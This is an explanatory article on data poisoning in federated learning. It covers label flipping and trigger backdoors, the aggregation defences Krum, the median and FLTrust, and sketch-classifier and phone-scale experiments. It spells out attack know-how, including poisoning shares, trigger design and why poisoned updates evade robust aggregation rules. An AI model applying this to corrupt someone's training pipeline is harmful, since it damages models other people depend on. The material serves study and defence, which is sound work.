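# Label-Flipping and Trigger-Based Data Poisoning Without Access to the Model, and How Well Aggregation Defences Remove It

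## What the attacker can touch and how contributions are combined

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters or adds training examples to change how the trained model behaves. The training software still runs as its owner intended. The attacker does not edit the model directly and may never see it.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first known poisoning attack to 2006. Its target was software that generated signatures for spotting computer worms. They consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, but list some cases. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after less than a day of contact with Twitter users. Around the same time, attackers sent Gmail millions of emails to spoil its spam filter. Both systems kept learning from whatever strangers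 sent them.

Two simple forms of poisoning need no knowledge of the model. In label flipping, the attacker gives training examples wrong labels and leaves their content unchanged. In trigger-based poisoning, the attacker adds a small pattern to some examples and gives them all one chosen label, so that the model learns to produce that label whenever the pattern appears. A trainer who combines contributions from many parties may be able to limit poisoning by using a formula that restricts how far any one party can move the result.

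### Learning from labels

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, a classifier for handwritten digits assigns each picture to one of the classes 0 to 9. It contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and even a small network for this task can have more than a million of them. Given a picture, it combines the pixels with the parameters and returns a probability for each class. Before training, the parameters are random, so these probabilities are useless.

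Labels are what correct them. Each training example pairs a picture with a label, and a loss function turns the gap between the prediction and the label into a number. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled class. If the label is 3 and the model gave "3" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If the model gave it 0.05, the loss is about 3.0. The training software then works out the gradient, a list that records how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

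$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla \ell(x, y; w)$$

Here $w$ denotes the parameters, $x$ the picture, $y$ the label, $\ell$ the loss and $\eta$ the step size. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, usually on small batches of examples.

The formula does not check whether $y$ is correct. If somebody labels a picture of a 3 as "8", the step moves the parameters towards classifying that picture as an 8, using the same arithmetic as for a correct label.

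### One round of federated learning

Training examples are usually stored in one place. In federated learning they stay with the devices or organisations that produced them, called clients, which share only changes to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed this for phones, where the useful data (typed messages, photos) is too private to collect. They also pointed out that ordinary phone use produces the labels. The next word a person types is the label for the words before it, and a photo app can take its labels from which pictures its owner deletes or shares. An attacker can therefore supply bad labels just by using a phone.

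A round starts when the server picks a fraction of the clients at random and sends them the current parameters. Each of these clients runs ordinary training on its own examples, often for several passes, and ends up with slightly different parameters. The client's update is its new parameters minus the ones it received. The server, which never sees the clients' pictures or labels, combines the updates into one, applies the result to the shared model, and starts the next round.

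The standard way to combine is a weighted average:

$$\Delta = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} \, \Delta_k$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the update from client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of examples on that client and $n$ is the total over the participating clients. A client with 600 of 60,000 examples has a weight of one per cent. (In the original method clients return their whole parameter list and the server averages the lists, which comes to the same thing.)

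McMahan and colleagues stressed that one person's phone does not hold a representative sample of everybody's data. Some users type far more than others, and about different things. Because the data is heterogeneous, honest clients send updates that differ a good deal, which matters a lot for defence. Their study did not cover clients that send corrupted updates.

### Flipped labels, planted triggers and manipulated updates

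*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, describes a few versions of label flipping. In random flipping, the attacker gives each picture of a 3 a random label, which is likely to make the model worse in general. In class-to-class flipping, the attacker relabels threes as eights and leaves every other digit alone, so that the model reads threes as eights but otherwise works. The "inverse" version changes class $l$ to class $L - l - 1$, where $L$ is the number of classes. For digits, this swaps 0 with 9, 3 with 6, and so on.

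Vassilev and colleagues describe label flipping as a simple black-box strategy, but caution that using it to severely reduce a model's overall accuracy may require poisoning a large percentage of the training examples. Changing the model's answer on a few chosen inputs is easier. An attacker who controls labels can insert several copies of a target input into the training data with the wrong label, so that the model learns to give that label.

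In a trigger-based attack on a road-sign classifier, the attacker might paste a small yellow square onto some photographs of stop signs and label those photographs "speed limit". The square is the one thing the altered photographs share that ordinary stop signs lack, and it predicts their label perfectly, so lowering the training loss also teaches the model to link the square to "speed limit". Because the other photographs are untouched, the trained model still classifies a plain stop sign correctly, but it classifies a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. The first attack of this kind, BadNets, dates from 2017. In some versions the attacker cannot change the labels, and these typically need more poisoned examples.

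Model poisoning in federated learning also starts at a client, but it doesn't require poisoned examples. The attacker sends the server a manipulated update, such as an honest update with its sign reversed or multiplied by fifty. Some attacks poison the data and then scale up the resulting update. Zhang and colleagues call these hybrids, but the scaling alone requires control of the training software, so in terms of access they belong with model poisoning.

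### Four levels of access

An attacker with the least access can change only the labels, as a hired annotator or a phone user whose taps become labels can. The attacker needs the list of classes to flip labels at random, and must also choose a source and a target class to flip one class into another. Neither attack requires knowing the model's architecture (the layout of the network), parameters or gradients. This attacker cannot add a trigger such as a yellow square to the pictures, but could in principle relabel pictures that already share a feature, such as all those of dogs with red collars.

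An attacker who adds examples to a shared dataset also controls their content. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a passive route, leaving corrupted material on the web for a collector's software to pick up, and an active one, sending it directly to a system that accepts submissions, such as a spam filter. The attacker must know the classes, the target and something about how collected material is labelled. Often the collector assigns the labels, so the attacker controls only the content. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware-scanning service, but antivirus programs decide whether it counts as malware. Again, the attacker does not need to know the architecture, parameters or gradients. The main constraint is quantity, since the attacker's examples are a small part of a large dataset.

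Someone who controls a federated client's data, but not its software, can poison every example that client holds. They might type nonsense on a phone keyboard for a month or fill its photo album with doctored pictures. They still need to know only the label set and, for a targeted attack or a trigger, the target class. The current parameters pass through the device each round, but the attack doesn't use them. It also requires no knowledge of other people's data. Goldblum and colleagues count the lack of this knowledge as a real weakness of federated attackers, who see only a small slice of the whole. The client's weight in the average limits the damage, as does the server calling on it only in some rounds.

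A black-box attacker, who does not know the model's parameters or gradients but may see its outputs, can do everything described so far. So can a no-box attacker, who does not see the outputs either, because label flipping and trigger-based poisoning both follow a procedure that the attacker can fix before training starts, without feedback.

An attacker who controls a client's software escapes most of the limits. The server sends the parameters every round, so the attacker has them and can compute gradients, change the step size or make up an update. Crude attacks, such as sending random noise or reversing the update's sign, require no knowledge of other clients' updates. More sophisticated attacks use the honest clients' updates, or the server's rule for combining them, to find a harmful update that looks ordinary. The early robust rules were designed to resist this attacker, who is much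 stronger than one who only mislabels photographs.

A backdoor attacker also needs access to the model's inputs after training. The backdoor does nothing until the trigger appears, so somebody has to put the yellow square on a real stop sign once the system is in use. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. A label-flipping attacker has nothing left to do after training, because the model will misread threes that other people write. But label flipping is easier to detect, since it causes errors on ordinary inputs that an ordinary test can reveal, whereas a backdoored model can score perfectly on the same test.

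### Rules for combining updates

An aggregation rule is the formula the server uses to combine many updates into one. A real update is a list with one entry per parameter, but a single entry is enough to show how the rules work. Suppose five clients with equal weights send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 9.0, and the client that sent 9.0 is malicious. The average of the four honest values is 1.0.

The plain average of all five updates is 2.6. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single malicious client who knows the other updates can force an average, or any other fixed weighted sum in which every client has a nonzero weight, to take any value. To make the average −1.0 here, the attacker needs the five updates to sum to −5.0. The honest updates sum to 4.0, so the attacker sends −9.0. "Byzantine" is the term in distributed computing for a participant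 that may behave in any way.

Norm clipping limits the size of each update before averaging. If an update's length (its norm) exceeds a threshold $M$, the server shrinks it to length $M$ without changing its direction. With $M = 1.5$, the malicious update of 9.0 becomes 1.5, the honest updates are unchanged, and the average is 1.1. The malicious client still affects the average, but it can contribute at most 1.5 divided by 5, or 0.3.

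The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value across clients for each parameter separately, which is 1.0 here. It would still be 1.0 if the attacker sent nine million instead of 9.0. The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately. It discards a fixed fraction of the highest values and the same fraction of the lowest, then averages the rest. Removing one value from each end drops 0.9 and 9.0, and the mean of the remaining 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 is about 1.03. The 0.9 came from an honest client, and trimming normally discards some honest contributions in this way.

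Krum, introduced by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates instead of single parameters. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious. It scores each update by summing the squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, then uses only the update with the lowest score. With $n = 5$ and $f = 1$, each score uses two neighbours. The two updates of 1.0 score 0.01 each, since the other 1.0 is at distance zero and 0.9 or 1.1 is at distance 0.1. The updates 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02 each, and 9.0 scores about 126, so Krum returns 1.0. The theory requires $2f + 2 < n$, so at least five clients are needed to tolerate one attacker.

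Krum compares each update with only its nearest neighbours because picking the update closest to all the others works against one attacker but not against two who cooperate. Suppose five honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, one malicious client sends 25 to shift the average, and another sends 5. The average of all seven is then exactly 5. The update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others is always the one nearest the average, so the server picks the attacker's 5. Krum with $f = 2$ counts three neighbours, gives the 5 a score of about 47 and each 1.0 a score of 0.01, and picks 1.0.

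Krum uses only one of the five updates, which wastes the work of the other honest clients. Multi-Krum therefore averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, and Krum is the case $m = 1$. With $m = 4$, multi-Krum excludes the 9.0, and the remaining updates average 1.0. Practitioners have preferred multi-Krum for years without any proof that it was robust. The 2017 paper left that question open for this simple version, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) answered it in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

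The paper's guarantee limits how large the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average can be, divided by the variance of the honest updates. For five clients with one attacker, this ratio is at most about 4.4 for multi-Krum with $m = 4$ and about 7.8 for Krum, and no rule can guarantee a ratio below one third. The allowed error therefore grows with the spread of the honest updates. In the example, the honest variance is 0.005, so multi-Krum's output must stay within about 0.15 of the honest average whatever the fifth client sends. If the honest clients had instead sent 0, 1, 1 and 2, their average would be the same but their spread would be ten times as wide, and the guarantee would allow an error of about 1.5.

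To apply any of these rules, the server must also see each client's update individually. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that masks each update to protect privacy, makes that screening impossible, as Goldblum and colleagues note. Some defences require more than the updates. FLTrust, for instance, compares each update with one that the server computes on its own small, clean dataset.

### Why poisoned data rarely looks like 9.0

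An attacker who controls only data has to let the client's software compute the update, which limits how far the attacker can distort it. With the usual loss, the push that an example gives to a class's score equals the label (1 if the example is labelled as that class, 0 if not) minus the probability the model currently gives that class. A wrong label can reverse the direction of this push, but its size can never exceed 1.

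Suppose the model already gives "3" a probability of 0.9 on pictures of threes. A correctly labelled three pushes the score for "3" up by 0.1, while a three labelled "8" pushes it down by 0.9. If a client has 200 threes and relabels 20 of them as "8", the 180 correct ones push the score up by 18 in total and the 20 wrong ones push it down by 18, so the first step of the client's training leaves the score roughly unchanged. Honest clients report a modest positive number for this score, while this client reports a number near zero, which does not look suspicious.

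Relabelling more examples makes the attack easier to detect. A client that relabels all 200 threes pushes the model nine times as hard as an honest client with the same pictures, and in the opposite direction, a difference that a robust rule could catch. But the difference is mostly in the parameters that separate threes from eights, while Krum measures distance over all the parameters, including those for the other eight digits, where the client behaves like the others. A trigger can be even harder to detect. The client's training on clean pictures agrees with the others', and its additional training concerns a yellow square that appears in nobody else's data, so the honest updates do not counteract it.

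Heterogeneous data makes a poisoned contribution harder to distinguish from honest ones. The table shows the result of every rule on the original five numbers and on a second set, in which the honest clients send 0.2, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.8 and the poisoned client sends 0.0. The honest average is 1.0 in both sets.

| Rule | One plain outlier (0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, **9.0**) | Scattered honest updates (0.2, 0.8, 1.2, 1.8, **0.0**) |
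|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Clipping at 1.5, then average | 1.1 | 0.74 |
| Median | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Trimmed mean (one off each end) | 1.03 | 0.73 |
| Krum ($f = 1$) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Multi-Krum ($f = 1$, $m = 4$) | 1.0 | 0.55 |

In the right-hand column, no robust rule beats the plain average, and some do much worse. Multi-Krum discards 1.8, which came from an honest client with unusual data, and keeps the poisoned 0.0. This result depends on a convenient arrangement of honest clients, and other arrangements would favour the robust rules. But a rule that removes unusual updates removes malicious ones only to the extent that they are unusual, and updates trained on poisoned data may not be.

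Partition voting combines contributions without comparing updates. The trainer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and returns the class that most of the models predict. An altered example sits in only one part and can change at most one vote, so the trainer can prove how many altered examples a given prediction can withstand.

### Measuring an attack

Experiments on these attacks mostly report attack success rate and clean accuracy. Attack success rate is the share of attacked test inputs that receive the label the attacker wants. For a trigger, the experimenter adds the pattern to test pictures and counts how many the model assigns to the target class. For a class-to-class flip, the experimenter leaves the pictures unchanged and measures, for example, the share of threes that the model classifies as eights. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test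 inputs that the model classifies correctly.

An attack's success rate means little without the background rate, which is the rate for a model that nobody attacked. If a clean model reads 12 out of 1,000 threes as eights, the background rate is 1.2 per cent, and an attack that brings the figure to 11.2 per cent has added ten percentage points. For trigger attacks, the count should exclude test pictures that already belong to the target class. Otherwise, in a test set with ten equally common classes, a perfect model with no backdoor would score ten per cent by classifying those pictures correctly.

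Attack success rate and clean accuracy need to be read together. A model that labels every image "8" has an attack success rate of 100 per cent, but its clean accuracy is about 10 per cent, so nobody would deploy it. A successful backdoor combines a high success rate with clean accuracy close to that of an unattacked model. Class-to-class flipping is almost as hard to notice from clean accuracy, because threes are only a tenth of the digits. Even if the model misreads every three and is otherwise unharmed, an accuracy of 98 per cent falls only to about 88, and a partial success may lower it by a point or two, which looks like ordinary variation between training runs. Random flipping has no target label, so its only measure is the drop in clean accuracy.

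## Both attacks on a ten-client sketch classifier

In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) ran label flipping and a trigger attack on the same small federated model, using the same malicious clients for both. They built the experiment for a summer school in Paris in October 2026. The malicious clients change only their own training examples and otherwise follow the protocol, so both attacks are pure data poisoning.

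### Ten clients and a frozen network

The model sorts doodles from the online game Quick, Draw! into ten classes: line, circle, square, triangle, star, T-shirt, smiley face, sun, cloud and donut. Perifanis and Pavlidis started with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained every layer on 40,000 doodles in one place, reaching 97.5 per cent accuracy, and then froze all but the last layer. The frozen part turns each doodle into a list of 1,280 numbers, which the last layer, or head, combines into one score per class. The federated stage changes only the head's 12,810 parameters, 1.3 per cent of the network's total.

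The ten clients each hold between 1,015 and 1,890 doodles, with classes unevenly represented. Suns make up 35 per cent of one client's data and smiley faces 39 per cent of another's, and some clients lack up to three classes. The doodles are harder than average because Perifanis and Pavlidis picked those on which the centrally trained model had the highest loss. All ten clients take part in each of 50 rounds, and the server combines their updates by the usual weighted average. Without an attacker, clean accuracy starts at 97.66 per cent and ends at 97.64 per cent.

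A malicious client flips labels by relabelling all its circles as donuts. It plants the trigger by taking 20 per cent of its training doodles (none of them donuts), turning a fixed pattern of 32 pixels white in the bottom-right corner of each, and labelling them as donuts. The success rates below are for 500 ordinary circles in the label-flipping attack and 4,500 non-donut doodles with the pattern added in the trigger attack.

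| Malicious clients | Weight in the average | Circles relabelled | Flip success | Doodles with trigger | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.4% |
| One | 9.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Three | 34.3% | 64.3% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 21.9% |
| Five | 50.1% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 10.0% | 31.3% |
| All ten | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 20.0% | 54.7% |

Each row comes from a single run, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. Perifanis and Pavlidis rebuilt the evaluation set with a different random seed, and 3,990 of its 5,000 doodles had already been used as central training data, including 403 of the 500 circles. Comparisons between rows are still fair because every run uses the same doodles. But a circle the model has trained on may be harder to flip than a new one, so the flip might do somewhat better on new drawings.

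### Why relabelled circles need a majority

Five malicious clients with half the weight in the average achieved nothing by flipping labels, while three with a third of the weight had some success. This is because each example pushes a class's score by its label (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) derives this rule from the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual loss function.

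Suppose that the model cannot tell one circle from another, and that a share $q$ of the circles carries the label "donut". Let $p$ be the probability of "donut" that the model gives to a circle. Each relabelled circle pushes the donut score up by $1 - p$, and each correctly labelled circle pushes it down by $p$. The average push is

$$q(1-p) + (1-q)(0-p) = q - p$$

This is positive while $p$ is below $q$ and negative while $p$ is above it, so training settles at $p = q$. If 21.4 per cent of the circles are labelled "donut", the best-fitting model gives "donut" a probability of 21.4 per cent and "circle" 78.6 per cent. A classifier returns the most probable class, so it still predicts "circle" for every circle, but with less confidence. The prediction changes only when $q$ passes one half, and then it changes for all the circles at once.

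Real drawings are less uniform. A wobbly circle with a smudge in the middle might have a 30 per cent chance of being a donut even in clean data. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) gives a formula for the fitted probability when there are two classes. If the clean probability of "donut" is $r$ and a share $q$ of the circles becomes donuts, the formula gives

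$$p = (1-q)\,r + q$$

For a perfectly clear circle, $r$ is 0 and the threshold is one half, as before. For the smudged circle, $r$ is 0.3, and the answer changes once $q$ passes about 0.29. So an attacker without a majority can still change how the classifier labels ambiguous drawings.

*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that poisoned labels leave the best possible classifier unchanged exactly when every input keeps its most likely class. This is also why random wrong labels do so little harm. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for every clean one in a set of handwritten digits, and their network still scored above 90 per cent. Of 101 labels on similar threes, about 11 are "3" (the clean one and a tenth of the random ones) and about 10 are assigned to each other digit, so the true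 class is still slightly more common than any other. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove that evenly spread wrong labels are harmless, given enough data and a suitable network, up to a share of $(K-1)/K$ for $K$ classes, which is 90 per cent for ten classes. An attacker who assigns all the wrong labels to one class needs a share of only about 50 per cent to change the most likely class.

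### What the circles show

Perifanis and Pavlidis chose the malicious clients afresh for each setting, and the groups of three and five share only one client. This separated the number of attackers from the amount of poison, though choosing new clients each time usually makes results harder to compare. The group of three happened to include clients with many circles, so it relabelled 888 of the 1,381 circles in the training data (64.3 per cent), while the group of five relabelled only 296 (21.4 per cent). The five ended at a success rate of 0.6 per cent, the same as with no attack, while the three reached 12.6 per cent.

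That roughly fits the majority argument. With 64.3 per cent of circles relabelled, the argument predicts that the model should eventually misclassify nearly all clear circles. After 50 rounds it misclassified about one in eight, and the rate was still rising slowly, from 11.8 per cent at round 40. This is probably because the model already classified circles well when the federated stage began, and small steps take a long time to undo that. The clients' circles, chosen for being difficult, may also look unlike the evaluation circles, in which case the head could learn to label odd-looking circles as donuts while still classifying neat ones correctly. The experiment had no setting between 21.4 and 64.3 per cent, so the results are consistent with a threshold at one half but don't show where the threshold is.

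When all ten clients flipped the labels on their circles, the success rate passed 50 per cent in round 6 and ended at 97.8 per cent. Clean accuracy fell by 9.7 points, almost exactly the drop expected from losing one class in ten. With three malicious clients, it fell by only 1.1 points.

The threshold exists because a classifier outputs only its top answer. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (Shah and Ghosh, 2026) studies the same flip on models that generate images of a requested class, where there is no such threshold. If 30 per cent of clients relabel all their threes as twos, and the two digits are equally common, about 23 per cent of the images labelled "2" are really threes. In the paper's analysis, a generator that learns this mixture produces a 3 at the same rate when asked for a 2. The damage therefore grows with the relabelled share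 from the start.

### The original attack, and damage below one half

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) established targeted label flipping as an attack on federated learning, and their results look at first like a counterexample. The team divided two image collections evenly among 50 participants: CIFAR-10, colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and Fashion-MNIST, small grey pictures of clothes. The server drew five participants at random in each of 200 rounds. Malicious participants relabelled every picture of one class as another, such as dogs as cats. Because the data was spread evenly, the share of malicious participants was also roughly the share of dog pictures that were relabelled.

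Tolpegin and colleagues measured recall, the share of a class's test pictures that the model labels correctly. Recall for dogs fell by 8 points with 10 per cent of participants malicious, 25 points with 20 per cent, 50 points with 30 per cent and 69 points with 40 per cent, when the model recognised almost no dogs. The clothing model was more resistant but still lost between 37 and 45 points at 40 per cent, depending on the pair of classes. Overall accuracy on the photographs fell only from 78.3 to 74.4 per cent, because the other classes were barely affected.

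All of this happened with fewer than half of the participants malicious. Ambiguity between classes explains some of the damage, since even an unattacked model labelled about 200 of 1,000 test dogs as cats. But it can't explain all of it. The unattacked model mistook only 16 aeroplanes for birds, yet relabelling aeroplanes as birds reduced recall by 73 points when 40 per cent of participants were malicious.

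The random draw of participants probably matters too. If 15 of the 50 participants are malicious, a round of five includes three or more of them about 15 per cent of the time, and the model changes quickly in response to the latest participants. In the default setting of 10 per cent malicious participants, final recall for dogs averaged 57.5 per cent if at least one of them was in the last round, and 73.1 per cent if none was. When Tolpegin and colleagues confined the poisoning to the first 75 rounds, the model recovered. The gradient argument predicts this recovery, because once the wrong labels stop, each correctly labelled dog produces a large correction to a model that gives "cat" a high probability on dogs.

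But even when 40 per cent of participants are malicious, they form a majority in only about 31 per cent of rounds, which seems too few to wipe out a class. I don't expect the threshold to be exact, because it applies to the model that best fits everyone's pooled data, and averaging separately trained models only approximates that model.

 

A malicious participant has no pictures labelled "dog" left, so its local training lowers the dog score throughout, while an honest participant's training raises it less and less as its predictions improve. The averaged model can therefore start misclassifying dogs before the attackers hold half the dog pictures. This effect should be weaker in the sketch experiment, where clients train only the head of an already accurate model.

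### Why a trigger meets no opposition

The trigger attack did better than the label-flipping attack with far less poisoned data. Three malicious clients put the pattern on 6.8 per cent of all training doodles and reached a success rate of 21.9 per cent. Five clients put it on 10 per cent and reached 31.3 per cent.

The same gradient explains the difference. In the flipping attack, honest clients hold circles labelled "circle", which counteract the circles labelled "donut". In the trigger attack, no honest client holds a doodle with the corner pattern, so every training example with the pattern is labelled "donut" and $q$ is 1 among those examples, however many there are. Training therefore keeps raising the donut score until the model gives "donut" a probability of nearly 1 whenever the pattern is present.

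Honest data counteracts the trigger only indirectly. Adding the pattern shifts the 1,280 numbers that the frozen network computes, and the head has to learn to associate this shift with "donut". If ordinary doodles share part of the shift, their donut scores rise too, and training on their correct labels weakens the association. More triggered data overcomes more of this effect, so the attack's success grows gradually rather than appearing only once there is a malicious majority. With all ten clients malicious, clean accuracy dipped to 95.9 per cent in round 10, then recovered to 96.8, which suggests that the head first raised the donut score too broadly and then learned to separate doodles with the pattern from those without.

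Freezing the earlier layers limits the attack, because the head has to detect the pattern using features learned for other purposes. In a fully trainable network, those layers could learn to detect the pattern directly, so the same attack would probably exceed the 54.7 per cent success rate it reached here with every client malicious. That rate might also have kept rising with more training, since the rate with five malicious clients rose from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent over the last ten rounds. With five malicious clients, clean accuracy ended about half a point below the control, which is too small a drop to have alerted anybody.

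Every malicious client triggers 20 per cent of its data, so the amount of triggered data rises with the malicious clients' weight. These runs therefore can't separate the effects of the two, whereas the circles did for flipping.

### FLTrust, step by step

Perifanis and Pavlidis then repeated every run with FLTrust as the aggregation rule. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) calls the server's own small, clean dataset the root set.

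1. At the start of a round, the server sends the current model to the clients and also trains its own copy on the root set. The resulting change, $\Delta_0$, is the reference update.
2. For each client's update $\Delta_k$, the server computes the cosine of the angle between $\Delta_k$ and $\Delta_0$. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
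3. The server replaces negative cosines with 0. The result is the client's trust score, $s_k$.
4. The server stretches or shrinks every client's update to the length of the reference update.
5. The server averages the rescaled updates, weighting each by its trust score, and applies the result to the model.

In symbols, the combined update is

$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_k s_k \, \tilde{\Delta}_k}{\sum_k s_k}, \qquad s_k = \max\bigl(0, \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0)\bigr), \qquad \tilde{\Delta}_k = \frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_k\|}\,\Delta_k$$

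In a two-parameter example, the reference update is (1, 0), an honest client sends (0.8, 0.6) and a malicious one sends (6, −8). Their plain average is (3.4, −3.7), which the malicious client dominates. FLTrust gives the honest client a score of 0.8 and the malicious one 0.6, and shrinks the malicious update to (0.6, −0.8). The weighted average is then about (0.71, 0). The malicious client still has 43 per cent of the weight, but the size of its update no longer gives it extra influence.

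Both the cut-off at zero and the rescaling matter. Cao and colleagues tested versions without them on handwritten digits, where the full rule had an error rate of 5 per cent. When they allowed negative scores, label flipping raised the error to 90 per cent. When they dropped the rescaling, an attacker who multiplied its trigger-trained updates by 100 (a form of model poisoning) raised it to 94 per cent. With the full rule, 20 per cent malicious clients and a root set of 100 examples, the error under label flipping was within two percentage points of the error for plain averaging without an attack on each of their six datasets.

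The root set has to be representative as well as clean. Cao and colleagues tested one in which 80 per cent of the examples came from a single class, using digits spread evenly among clients. The error was 5 per cent without an attack, but label flipping raised it to 78 per cent. On CIFAR-10, an equally skewed root set ruined the model even without an attack.

### Down-weighted, never excluded

For the root set in the sketch experiment, Perifanis and Pavlidis took 1,000 doodles, 100 per class, from the data for central training, so they did not have to collect any more. Under FLTrust, the success rate of the label flip by three malicious clients fell from 12.6 to 0.8 per cent. The trigger attack's success rate fell from 21.9 to 1.8 per cent with three malicious clients and from 31.3 to 4.0 per cent with five. Without an attack, clean accuracy was within a few hundredths of a point of that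 under plain averaging. However, the root set came from the same pool as the evaluation doodles, which favours the defence, and the attackers did not try to adapt to the defence.

The trust scores show how this happened. The table gives averages over the 50 rounds.

| Attack | Malicious clients | Honest trust | Malicious trust | Malicious weight, plain average | Malicious weight, FLTrust | Success under FLTrust |
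|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | Three | 0.41 | 0.23 | 34.3% | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| Flip | Five | 0.43 | 0.29 | 50.1% | 39.8% | 0.6% |
| Flip | All ten | – | 0.23 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Trigger | Three | 0.42 | 0.22 | 34.3% | 18.2% | 1.8% |
| Trigger | Five | 0.43 | 0.16 | 50.1% | 26.6% | 4.0% |
| Trigger | All ten | – | 0.25 | 100% | 100% | 50.2% |

FLTrust gave no client a score of zero in any round of any run. Most of a malicious client's data is clean (80 per cent in the trigger attack, at least 64 per cent in the label-flipping attack), so its update mostly agrees with the reference. FLTrust gave these clients less weight but still used their updates.

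FLTrust may counter the label flip simply by reducing the malicious clients' weight. Three malicious clients held 64.3 per cent of the circles, and FLTrust cut their weight from 34.3 to 19.0 per cent. If their circles lose influence in proportion, the relabelled share drops to roughly 45 per cent and the honest labels regain their majority. This rough calculation ignores the rescaling, but it is consistent with the return to nearly the background rate.

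Giving malicious clients less weight slows a trigger attack, but it doesn't have the same effect as on label flipping, because there is no honest majority to restore. With five malicious clients, success under FLTrust rose from 3.0 per cent at round 40 to 4.0 per cent at round 50, and the run doesn't show where it would stop rising. Perifanis and Pavlidis also credit the rescaling, because success fell by much more than the malicious clients' weight. That inference is shaky, since success was never proportional to weight. Under plain averaging, one malicious client with 9.8 per cent of the weight had almost no success with its trigger. A run with trust scores but no rescaling would settle whether the rescaling contributed.

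FLTrust offers no real protection when every client is malicious. The label flip again reached 97.8 per cent, passing 50 per cent in round 9 instead of round 6, and the trigger attack reached 50.2 per cent instead of 54.7. The formula divides by the sum of the trust scores, so low scores for every client cancel out. The server's own clean update sets only the scores and the length to which client updates are scaled. Cao and colleagues tried adding the server's update to the average with a trust score of 1. On handwritten digits without an attack, this raised the error from 5 to 7 per cent, and it left the rule vulnerable to an attack designed against it.

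The small head may also have made the malicious clients easier to spot. Jebreel and colleagues trained a network of about 11 million parameters twice on one client's photographs, once with correct labels and once with cats relabelled as dogs. The two complete updates differed in direction by only 0.41 degrees, but the parts for the parameters that feed the cat and dog scores differed by 115 degrees. FLTrust compares complete updates, so it would have given the honest and poisoned versions almost identical trust scores. But in the sketch classifier, a fifth of all the parameters that clients send feed the circle and donut scores.

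## Label flipping against federated learning at the scale of phones

In the sketch experiment, each malicious client was a tenth of the federation, a share that few attackers could control in the much larger federations of phones. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) points to production systems at Google, Apple and Meta, and reports that federated learning has scaled to millions of devices.

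*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021; IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2022) tested how much damage an attacker could do with a more plausible share of clients. Earlier attack papers had usually given the attacker 20 to 50 per cent of 50 to 100 clients. Google's keyboard, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to hold a quarter of its clients.

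The paper covers only untargeted attacks, which aim to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. Its main finding is that plain averaging withstands them far better than researchers had believed, as long as compromised clients are rare.

### Poisoning once, without seeing the model

The data-only attacker in the paper alters the examples on some phones once, before training begins, and never sees the model's parameters or outputs. Using the phone doesn't reveal those outputs, because the model that suggests words to the user is separate from the one in training. The attacker therefore has no feedback for adjusting the poison later.

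Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker who only poisons data could realistically compromise at most about 0.1 per cent of clients, and one who breaks into phones to manipulate their updates at most 0.01 per cent. Out of a billion phones, those limits are a million and 100,000.

Their case for such low numbers is mostly about cost. The attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, rent a network of hijacked devices, or compromise a popular app. The attacker would also have to get past anti-malware and anti-abuse checks, and engineers would have to update the malicious code often to match changes in the app. Anybody with that much access could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider who could reach ten per cent of the clients could probably also control the server, and then wouldn't need poisoning.

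These arguments apply mainly to attackers who break into phones. For attackers who can change only the data, Shejwalkar and colleagues say just that the attack needs less access, so it can affect more phones. Both upper limits come from surveys of the field and discussions among experts, and nobody measured them.

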